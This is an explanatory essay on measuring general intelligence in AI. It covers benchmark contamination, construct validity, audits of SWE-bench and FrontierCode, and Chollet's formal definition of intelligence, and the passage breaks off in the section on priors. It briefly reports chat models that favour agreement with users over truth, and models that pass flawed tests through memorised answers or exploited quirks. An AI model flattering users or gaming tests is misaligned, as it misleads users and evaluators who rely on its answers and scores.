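# Measuring general intelligence in AI: performance on specified tasks versus open-ended adaptability

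## Tasks, benchmarks and two ideas of intelligence

Researchers usually measure artificial intelligence (AI) by giving a system tasks, such as translating a sentence, fixing a bug in a program or taking a physics exam, and scoring the results. General intelligence is harder to measure this way because it extends beyond any list of tasks an evaluator can write down. Critics argue that a high score may show only that the system, or the people who built it, met a specification.

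A specified task is one where the evaluator fixes the situations, permitted responses and scoring rule in advance. Open-ended adaptability is the ability to handle problems that neither the system nor its builders prepared for, including problems nobody has stated yet.

### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a specified task, or a collection of them, that many research groups use to compare their systems. It consists of items (the questions or situations), a permitted form of response (a letter, a number, a piece of code) and a rule for scoring the responses. In GSM8K, for example, the items are grade-school math word problems, the response is a short answer, and the answer earns credit if it exactly matches the correct one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of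 the score.

SWE-bench, a more elaborate benchmark, takes its items from real software projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the system receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must change the code to fix it. The scorer then runs two sets of tests that the system never sees. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

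Most benchmarks for learning systems also depend on a held-out test set. Builders adjust the system on one set of examples, the training data, and the evaluator scores it on different examples. Without this separation, a program that only stored every training example could get full marks.

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, notes that a fixed test set makes results reproducible, applies equally to every competitor, takes few resources to rerun and suits many kinds of task. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and became the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers accept a new method largely because it beats the best previous score. Benchmarks also become less useful as methods improve. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, which was once used to test new techniques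 and which researchers now regard as solved.

There is decent evidence that the competition produced real progress, at least in image recognition. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when researchers compared results on ImageNet, the central image collection in that field in the 2010s, with results on other data, the ranking of models carried over but the accuracy figures did not. The ranking held even on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which of two methods is better but a poor guide to how good either of them is, which makes it hard to infer a level of general intelligence from a score.

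### Contamination and construct validity

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. OpenAI compares it to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. The problem became acute when developers began training language models on huge collections of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available. Restricting access to a test set gives only partial protection. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that the test set's contents can still reach a model indirectly, for example when developers train one model on the output of another.

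*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an unusually direct check on four base models, which are language models that have had only their first round of training on text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model produced the complete question together with its reference answer, and neither had been in the input. By this standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1%. The ERNIE model also reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

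When the researchers withdrew credit for leaked items across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE fell from first to last among the four models, and its average dropped from 85.17 to 68.55. The adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. But the strict matching rule also misses any item that a model has memorised only in paraphrase.

A test can be free of contamination and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed it for qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good result would therefore not predict how well a model handles large numbers.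 Of the 445 benchmarks in their review, 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity.

The two faults can reinforce each other. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers vetted in 2024. OpenAI later audited 138 of them, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found material flaws in about 82 (59.4%). One problem's tests accepted only solutions containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description. A model that remembered the original fix would pass that item, while a competent programmer would fail it. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible.

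OpenAI at first recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

### Two ideas of intelligence

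Even if a test had no faulty items and all of it stayed secret, it would still be an open question whether skill at its tasks amounts to intelligence. Chollet argues that AI researchers have worked with two different ideas of intelligence, often without distinguishing them.

On one view, intelligence is a collection of skills at particular tasks. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Many of his contemporaries expected to achieve this by encoding human skills as rules and storing human knowledge in databases. Learning mattered so little to this approach that AI textbooks often left it out until the mid-1980s. On this view, measuring intelligence only requires choosing tasks and scoring performance on them.

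On the other view, intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Chollet also cites a definition of AI as making machines do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. He credits it, through a paraphrase, to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". The wording is José Hernández-Orallo's, and *AI Evaluation* (2014) presents it as a step beyond McCarthy's own definition of AI as making intelligent machines. McCarthy thought that better knowledge bases were the key to generality. The contrast between Minsky and McCarthy therefore simplifies the history, though the two ideas do differ. Chollet's own formal definition, which treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring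 skills, develops the second idea.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, traces it to a 1943 paper by Raymond Cattell, who divided adult mental capacity into "fluid" and "crystallized" ability. Fluid ability is a general capacity to perceive relations in new or old material. Crystallized ability consists of long-established habits of judgement in a particular field, which a person formed by using fluid ability and can now exercise without it. Cattell's correspondence indicates that he took the idea from Donald Hebb, a psychologist who had tested patients after brain surgery, and renamed it. Hebb had observed that a person may need intellectual power to produce a superior response for the first time "but not necessarily for its persistence".

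Current definitions are close to Cattell's. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* defines fluid intelligence as the use of deliberate procedures on novel problems that people cannot solve with earlier knowledge, and crystallised intelligence as the knowledge and skills they gain from experience and education. In Chollet's account, task skill corresponds to crystallised intelligence, and the ability to acquire skills corresponds to fluid intelligence. This comparison is useful, but it assumes that fluid ability produced the crystallised skill, as it does in humans, and that assumption fails for chess programs.

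### Chess and the moving goalposts

Since the 1960s, researchers have called chess the "drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, takes them to mean that chess is simple and familiar, and that experimenting on it can teach us about more complex systems. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell noted in 1973 that chess draws on planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Human players do need these abilities, and people naturally expected that a machine would need them too.

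In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best chess player, Garry Kasparov, with a program that searched through possible sequences of moves. According to Chollet, the machine and what its builders had learned were useful only for similar board games. There had been earlier signs of this narrowness. When a machine called Deep Thought first beat a grandmaster, McCarthy (1989) remarked that it had used millions of times as much computation as its opponent, and complained that chess programming had come to resemble a sport and a business.

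Chollet argues that good chess is evidence of general ability in a person but not in Deep Blue, because of where the skill came from. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also have served for learning many other things. Deep Blue's engineers used their own general abilities to work out how a machine could play chess, and then built the result into the program. Its play is therefore good evidence of the engineers' intelligence rather than the program's.

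The psychological evidence only partly supports the part of this argument about humans. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on overall cognitive ability. They find little evidence that chess lessons make children smarter, and think it more likely that smarter people take up the game and do well at it. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (2016), which pools earlier studies, reports a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, and 0.14 among ranked players. At a correlation of 0.24, fluid reasoning accounts for about 6% of the variation in skill.

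So chess skill is a weak guide to which of two people has more general ability. Chollet needs the more modest claim that anyone who has learned to play well has the ordinary human capacity to learn. The studies do not test that claim, because everyone in them has that capacity.

Defenders of AI have long been suspicious of this kind of reasoning. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who respond to each new success by saying that it is not really thinking. The complaint that critics keep changing the standard in this way is known as the "AI effect". McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, observed this within days of Kasparov's defeat, when many people were "rushing to assure us" that the machine was not actually intelligent. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, connects the changing standard to the lack of an agreed definition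 of intelligence: early researchers judged progress by particular capabilities, and what counted as intelligence changed as systems mastered them.

Chollet replies that the complaint confuses intelligence with what it produces. This seems right for chess. People had treated the game as a test of general ability because they believed that only a system with general ability could master it. Deep Blue showed that they were wrong, so it was reasonable to give up the test.

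But critics cannot give this reply after every success, or no result could ever count against them. The reply also fits a chess program better than a current language model. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) is sceptical of claims to general intelligence, but accepts that something has changed now that a single system performs plausibly in a wide range of contexts. To avoid the charge of moving the goalposts, critics should say which kind of success would count before the results come in.

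### Five things a test can fix in advance

Fletcher and Khan describe benchmarks as measures of competence in "closed worlds", and argue that human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict, information is partial and norms are ambiguous. Their description is reasonable, but a test can be closed in some respects and open in others. An evaluator can settle at least five things before the test begins. Comparing a child doing a sum at school with someone who has just taken over a failing shop shows the difference each one makes.

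1. The items. A teacher puts 14 × 6 on Friday's test. A child who saw the paper on Thursday need only remember 84. The shopkeeper has no such paper, and cannot know whether the morning will bring an angry supplier or a broken freezer.
2. The rule that solves them. The child has learned a method of multiplication that works for every sum on the page. The shopkeeper knows of no method that reliably brings customers back, and has to find out what works in this shop.
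3. The goal. The child must find the correct product. The shopkeeper could try to raise profits, clear the debts, protect the staff's jobs or sell the business at a decent price, and progress on one of these may set back another.
4. The representation, meaning which objects, actions and information count. The sum contains two numbers and a multiplication sign, and the child may respond only by writing digits. The shopkeeper has to work out whether a new bus route matters, and can do things that nobody has listed as options, such as moving the entrance to the other street.
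5. The choice of which problem to work on. The teacher chose multiplication. The shopkeeper may spend a year adjusting prices when the real trouble is the location, or may decide that the shop is not worth saving.

An ordinary benchmark fixes all five and hides only the test items, and contamination removes that protection. Evaluators can hide more, as in the ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet began. There the test-taker must work out the rule and, in the newest version, the goal as well.

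Hiding a goal is still different from leaving it open. An evaluator who hides the goal of a game has chosen one and written it into the scoring program. Nobody has chosen a goal for the shopkeeper, and there is no answer key for which of the shop's problems deserved attention first.

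## What a score on a fixed task does and does not show

By the time a system meets a benchmark, people have already made most of the decisions that the shopkeeper had to make alone. Critics of benchmarks build an argument on this:

1. The evaluator fixes the problem before the test begins.
2. A method made for that one problem can solve it as well as a general method can.
3. The builders of a system can supply such a method, either by working out the problem themselves or by training the system on enough examples.
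4. So a narrow system can score as highly as a general one, and the score alone does not reveal which kind of system earned it.

If the argument is right, a high score shows only that the system's responses met the evaluator's specification. High scorers may still have general ability, but anyone who credits them with it needs further evidence. The physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that no test could establish general ability.

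### How builders can do the solving

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, bases the argument on Herbert Simon's idea of a well-structured problem, which has a definite criterion for testing a solution, a known set of possible states and a known set of moves between them. Chess is well structured, but climate change is ill-structured because people first have to decide whether to emit less carbon, take it out of the air or build flood barriers, and afterwards they may be unable to tell whether their choice worked. When researchers apply AI to an ill-structured problem, somebody usually turns it into a well-structured one first, which Roitblat thinks is the hard part.

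Bongard problems come from a 1970 book on pattern recognition. Each has six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver must say what feature the drawings on one side share and those on the other lack. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do passably well on a version of these problems. The network had already been trained on a million images composed from 24 basic shapes. It was given five drawings from each side and only had to pick which of two further drawings belonged on the left. It did not have to identify the feature, as the original task requires. Roitblat concludes that most of the intelligence in the system was Kharagorgiev's.

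Builders can also get a high score by adding data. Chollet describes a table that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. The table works only when the new situation is close to one it has stored, and adding entries does not change that. But if its builders can generate unlimited examples, it can master the game. Chollet compares this with OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and non-champion players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

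The people who build a system can solve the problem for it, but Roitblat goes too far in suggesting that they always do. He lists what people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the network design, the training task and the prompt, and credits the model only with adjusting its parameters. Most of these contributions concern how the model was made. Teachers and parents decide much of what a child learns, but we don't conclude that they solved the problems the child later solves as an adult.

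How much people contribute to solving the particular problem on the test matters more. For Deep Blue and the Bongard network, they contributed nearly everything. For a language model given a short request that is new to it, they may contribute little. Their contribution can be easy to miss. Roitblat cites a 2024 study that compared a language model working alone with doctors, some of whom could consult the model. The researchers spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, and Roitblat argues that the study really compared their prompts with the doctors'.

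### Block's lookup machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block challenged the Turing test with an extreme example of a purpose-made method. In the test, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. Block imagined programmers who write out and store every sensible conversation that would fit into the test. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until time runs out. The machine would converse as well as a person, but it would only be looking up what the programmers had written.

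Nobody could build this machine. If the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation in which the judge speaks 30 times can go in 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different ways. That is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

This does not damage Block's own argument, which was about what intelligence is. An imaginary machine is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies. But an evaluator wants to know how a real system passed a real test, and can ignore any method that could not exist.

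### Is the inference a fallacy?

Generalizing from Block, Roitblat argues that inferring general intelligence from a passed test commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if any system with general intelligence would pass the test, a system could also pass for some other reason.

WinoGrande, a test of common sense, grew out of an earlier set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In one of them, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A reader with common sense knows that "they" are the councilmen. But a program might get the same answer because the word "feared" appears more often near "councilmen" than near "demonstrators". Ten models had scored above 85% on WinoGrande, but their scores did not show which method any of them used.

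As a point of logic, Roitblat is right. But a doctor who infers measles from a rash also affirms the consequent, and so does nearly every scientist who supports a theory with a successful prediction. These inferences are probabilistic, and their strength depends on how likely the result would have been if the hypothesis were false. Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Let G be the hypothesis that a system has general ability. Then

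P(G | pass) / P(not G | pass) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(pass | G) / P(pass | not G)].

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a system has general ability, and thinks a system with that ability would pass the test 90% of the time. If the test is public and narrow, a system without general ability might pass 80% of the time, so a pass raises the evaluator's probability to only 11%. A pass would raise it to 67% if the test were so varied and so well hidden that a system without general ability would pass only 5% of the time.

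Roitblat's proposals are compatible with this reply. Roitblat calls for experiments that test whether a competence is general, and compares them to studies from the 1980s that tried to work out whether animals had learned specific associations or concepts. Those studies also relied on behaviour. The disagreement is therefore about whether success on existing benchmarks is improbable without general ability.

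A test is better evidence of generalisation if its tasks are varied and kept hidden, as Roitblat's discussion of Chollet's ARC puzzles inadvertently shows. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Roitblat suggests that a system could succeed without any reasoning if its builders generated all the possible patterns and paid people to label them. But a grid can have 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours, which allows 10⁹⁰⁰ grids. Even if only a tiny fraction of these made sensible puzzles, people could label only a sample, and the system would have to generalise from it. It might not have to generalise far, though, because builders can still overfit to ARC puzzles.

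### What existing benchmarks sample

A wide test supports a general conclusion only if its items represent the wider class of problems. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors argued that the field's most influential "general" benchmarks failed this condition. They said that collections such as ImageNet, for images, and GLUE, for language, held a limited and somewhat arbitrary selection of tasks, while researchers treated progress on them as progress towards general ability.

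Bean and colleagues reviewed later work more systematically. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of the benchmarks.

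Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% consisted entirely of artificial ones. Some random sampling from a defined space of tasks was used in 17.1%, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty were used to compare results in 16.0%. Some of the reviewers' judgements were difficult to make, and when two people coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). But unless the sampling figures are badly wrong, most of these benchmarks cannot support claims about a wider ability.

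Benchmarks with different names may also not measure different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They argued that if reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. The capability benchmarks often did not show this pattern. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject.

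The correlations between benchmark scores could reflect a general ability in AI, but a shared format or a shared skill at following instructions could also produce them. People's test scores also correlate across subjects, and psychologists have long taken that as evidence of a general factor. Desai and colleagues conclude only that the benchmarks may not be measuring separate concepts, and the data seem to support no stronger conclusion.

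### Goodhart's law

Even a representative test can become less informative once people start trying to do well on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. At first, systems that score well tend to be good in other ways too. Developers then try many changes and keep the ones that raise the score. Some of these changes make the system better in general, but others exploit quirks of the test, and those are often easier to find. As changes of the second kind accumulate, the score rises faster than the quality it once tracked.

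A model can score well on a task without serving the purpose behind it. Chollet observes that the winning models on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest. Nguyen gives the example of chat models whose answers favour agreement with the user over truth.

A system can exploit a test without intending to cheat. A network in training learns whatever patterns predict the right answer, and Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. In the Bayesian terms above, each such shortcut makes a system without general ability more likely to pass, so the same score becomes weaker evidence over time.

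Goodhart's law is a tendency, though, and its strength varies. Researchers competed on ImageNet for years, and its ranking of models still carried over to new data.

### Passing the tests and fixing the software

Both critics accept task performance as a measure when the specified task is the whole aim. Chollet calls it "perfectly appropriate" in that case, and Roitblat says the same of reading medical scans. Someone who only wants a program to play chess has no reason to care whether it can do anything else.

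Coding should fit this exception well, because people who give a bug to an AI system mostly want it fixed, whether or not the system has general intelligence. But a benchmark's tests may still leave out part of what they want, or require something they never asked for.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found both kinds of mismatch. Of the 138 problems examined, OpenAI classed 35.5% as having tests that required one way of writing the fix. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the problem description did not mention. In one case, programmers had fixed three related bugs together. The benchmark described only one of the bugs but tested for all three, so models often fixed only that bug and failed.

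OpenAI traces such faults to the tasks' origin in open-source projects. Contributors to these projects often settle the details in long exchanges, and, as OpenAI notes, they write tests to check one particular change rather than to define what every acceptable solution must do.

Some models passed faulty tasks because they had been trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. For at least some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. On another task, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had added this parameter.

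Researchers disagree about how common the faulty tests are. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. OpenAI's sample cannot be used to estimate the rate for the whole benchmark, because it came from problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests will be concentrated. But the roughly 82 flawed problems OpenAI found are already about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, so Epoch's estimate looks too low.

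### Would a maintainer accept it?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the opposite error, in which a fix passes the tests but is not good enough to use (METR, 2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written for 95 problems by five AI models released between 2024 and 2025. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

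Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the automated tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the software or did not fix the bug at all. This study is much better evidence than an earlier METR comparison, which covered only 18 tasks and one model and used METR's own staff as reviewers.

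METR notes that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a rejected change, and that better prompting might remove many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, though METR told them to overlook missing tests, an instruction that favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be much larger or smaller for current models. The study does show that a 60% score does not necessarily mean a system can resolve 60% of a project's bugs.

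FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to score code by the standards of project maintainers. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for projects they knew, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria. A solution that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" gets zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

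Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The grader also runs the system's own tests on the original, broken code. These tests should fail, because a test that passes on the broken code has missed the bug. Other checks look for unnecessary changes, and a language model rates qualities such as readability.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says that models have become very good at following careful specifications and that most coding benchmarks test this skill. It quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that names the algorithm to implement, the cases the hidden tests will cover and the required speed-up of at least 5,000-fold. FrontierCode's requests are short, and the system has to infer the rest from the existing code. For example, if a request mentions a bug that also exists in a related place, a thorough programmer would fix both.

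Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, and it separates models that had looked similar. Eight models scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the eight on both versions.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a similar gap on another benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-2 scored 92.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%, but on Terminal-Bench 4 they scored 27.3% and 55.8%. If the task Cognition quotes from Terminal-Bench 4 is typical, less complete instructions cannot explain that gap. Harder tasks may explain much of the spread on FrontierCode too, but neither comparison isolates the cause.

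FrontierCode also remains a specified task. Maintainers set their standards in advance and software applies them, so maintainers do not read each solution and decide whether they would accept it. One task is to add a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

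A maintainer could sensibly want that, but it is close to the kind of unstated requirement that OpenAI counted as a fault in SWE-bench Verified. The difference is whether a competent programmer could have inferred it. To guard against unfair criteria, Lu and colleagues had each task's author write a valid solution unlike the reference one and check that it passed. This check covers only alternatives that the author thought of, so a system with a better design that nobody had foreseen could still get zero.

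## Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Roughly, this is how much skill a system gains relative to its priors (what it already knows about a task) and its experience (what it learns from during training), with more credit for tasks where training is a poor guide to the test. The definition therefore discounts higher scores on a fixed task that come from builders putting the solution into the program or giving the system more examples to learn from. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, still uses this definition to explain what it means by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

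Chollet's later textbook, Deep Learning with Python, describes intelligence as a conversion ratio between the relevant information a system has and the range of new situations it can then handle. The 2019 paper expresses the idea as a formula, which requires exact definitions of "task", "system" and "information".

### Tasks, systems and skill programs

In the formalism, a task has four parts:

- a state, which records how things stand, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard
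- a situation generator, which uses the state to produce the next situation
- a scoring function, which takes the response to a situation and returns a score and some feedback
- an update rule, which changes the state after each response

The score is a number that measures how good the response was, and the feedback is what the system sees. They can be the same, but feedback can also reveal only part of the score, arrive long after the response or contain nothing useful. A chess player, for example, may not learn until the end of the game that an early move was a mistake.

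Chollet separates the system that learns from the program that acts. The learner, which he calls the intelligent system, has its own state, a function that generates "skill programs", and a rule for updating its state after feedback. A skill program takes in a situation and produces a response, and it may have working memory. In machine learning, the intelligent system would be a training algorithm together with the untrained network, and the skill program would be the trained network.

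Chollet treats skill as a property of a program and intelligence as a property of the process that produced it. Deep Blue was a skill program for chess, and the process that produced it took place largely in the minds of IBM's engineers. A language model that learned to translate French during training is a skill program for translation, but when the same model infers the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle from three examples, it is the intelligent system for that puzzle, and everything relevant that it absorbed in training counts as its priors.

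The system and the task interact in a training phase, which repeats these steps:

1. The task generates a situation.
2. The system generates a skill program without seeing that situation.
3. The skill program responds to the situation.
4. The scoring function returns a score and feedback.
5. The system uses the situation, the response and the feedback to update its state.
6. The task updates its own state.

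Chollet calls the full record of these interactions a curriculum. When training ends, the intelligent system generates a final skill program. In the evaluation phase, the task starts from a separate state and produces a new series of situations. The intelligent system is no longer involved, so the program must handle anything unexpected using what it already contains.

The program's skill is its average total score over all the ways the evaluation could go. The evaluator also picks a threshold, θ, above which a program counts as having solved the task. For simplicity, Chollet assumes the system starts every task with only what its builders put in. He notes that researchers could extend the set-up to systems that carry what they learn from one task to the next.

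### Measuring information by the length of programs

Chollet uses algorithmic information theory to compare how much a system knew with how much it had to work out. The theory measures the information in a string s by its algorithmic complexity, H(s), which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it.

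The relative version, H(s₁ | s₂), is the length of the shortest program that produces s₁ given s₂ as input. It is close to zero if s₂ is a copy of s₁, and about as large as H(s₁) if the two are unrelated. The difference between H(s₁) and H(s₁ | s₂) therefore measures how much information s₂ contains about s₁.

A skill program is also a string, so the same measure applies to it. Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold θ in evaluation. H(Sol) is the amount of information needed to specify a solution, and Chollet expresses every other quantity as a fraction of it.

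No general procedure can calculate H. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that the fractions can also depend heavily on the evaluator's choice of programming language. But researchers can compare the lengths of actual programs, even if they cannot prove that these are the shortest. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a check of this kind on newly designed games. The designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

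### Generalization difficulty

Chollet calls a task difficult to generalise on when the behaviour that worked best in training has to change a great deal to work in evaluation. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that gets the best possible score on the training situations. The generalization difficulty of the task is

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol).

If TrainSol already passes the evaluation, GD is zero. If TrainSol is no help in finding a solution, GD is close to 1.

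This may seem the wrong way round. Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data because they expect it to generalise, whereas Chollet uses the simplest program as an example of what may fail. He illustrates the point with three labelled points on a line:

| Position x | Label | When the program sees it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | False | training |
| 0.15 | True | training |
| −0.1 | True | evaluation |

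One of the shortest rules that fit the two training points is "x is greater than 0", but it gives the wrong answer for the third point. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the third point right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the True point and 0.65 away from the False one.

Chollet argues that the shortest program for past situations discards everything those situations did not require, some of which may be useful later. For example, the rule "x is greater than 0" does not record where the training points were. Preparing for an uncertain future takes extra information, which seems wasteful if the program is judged only on past situations.

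The example shows that training data may not determine which rule will work later, but it does not show that longer programs generally do better. With only two stored points, copying the nearer label is the same as using the rule "x is greater than −0.3", which is barely longer than the rule that failed. If the third label had been False, the shorter rule would have been right.

Some evidence also suggests that looking for short descriptions can work well. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built a network called CompressARC that starts each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle without any earlier training. It searches for a compact description of all the grids in the puzzle, without constraining the missing answer, and then reads off the answer that the description produces. With two guesses per puzzle, it solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. A more conventional network that also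 learned only from the puzzle it was attempting solved 0.75%.

This result is compatible with Chollet's argument. The rule "x is greater than 0" compresses only the answers to past questions, while CompressARC also has to describe the new input grid, so the new situation affects its answer. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and they used the benchmark's training puzzles to improve the design. In Chollet's terms, this gave it priors. Still, the result suggests that simplicity is a better guide to new cases than the example of three points on a line implies, at least when a system compresses the right thing.

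### Counting what the developers knew

The formula above compares training with evaluation but leaves out what the builders put into the system at the start. A chess program could easily handle positions it had never encountered because its engineers had built in knowledge that prepared it for positions of that kind. Chollet therefore distinguishes generalising to situations new to the system from generalising to situations new to both the system and its developers. He calls the second "developer-aware generalization", which is what his definition measures.

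To capture it, he adds the system's initial state, IS₀, to the information available:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol).

If the engineers have written the solution into the system, IS₀ contains it, and GD falls to almost zero however unfamiliar the test situations look. GD would also be almost zero for Block's lookup machine, because its initial state would already include every reply. GD therefore depends on the system as well as the task.

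Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) estimate something similar in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* by counting models instead of measuring programs. They take a large set of models that fit the training data and estimate what fraction would also do well on the test. The negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction is the amount of extra guidance, in bits, that a designer has to supply. For example, if one model in 1,024 generalises, the designer has to supply 10 bits.

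Good models are usually too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. Boopathy and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the error rates of the sampled models and use it to estimate the fraction of the original set that would fall below the target error. The earlier *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) started from the same fraction but provided only an upper bound on the guidance required. The newer estimate still depends on which models the researcher includes in the original set, much as Chollet's measure depends on the choice of programming language.

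### Priors and experience

Priors are the part of the solution that the system's initial state already supplies:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol).

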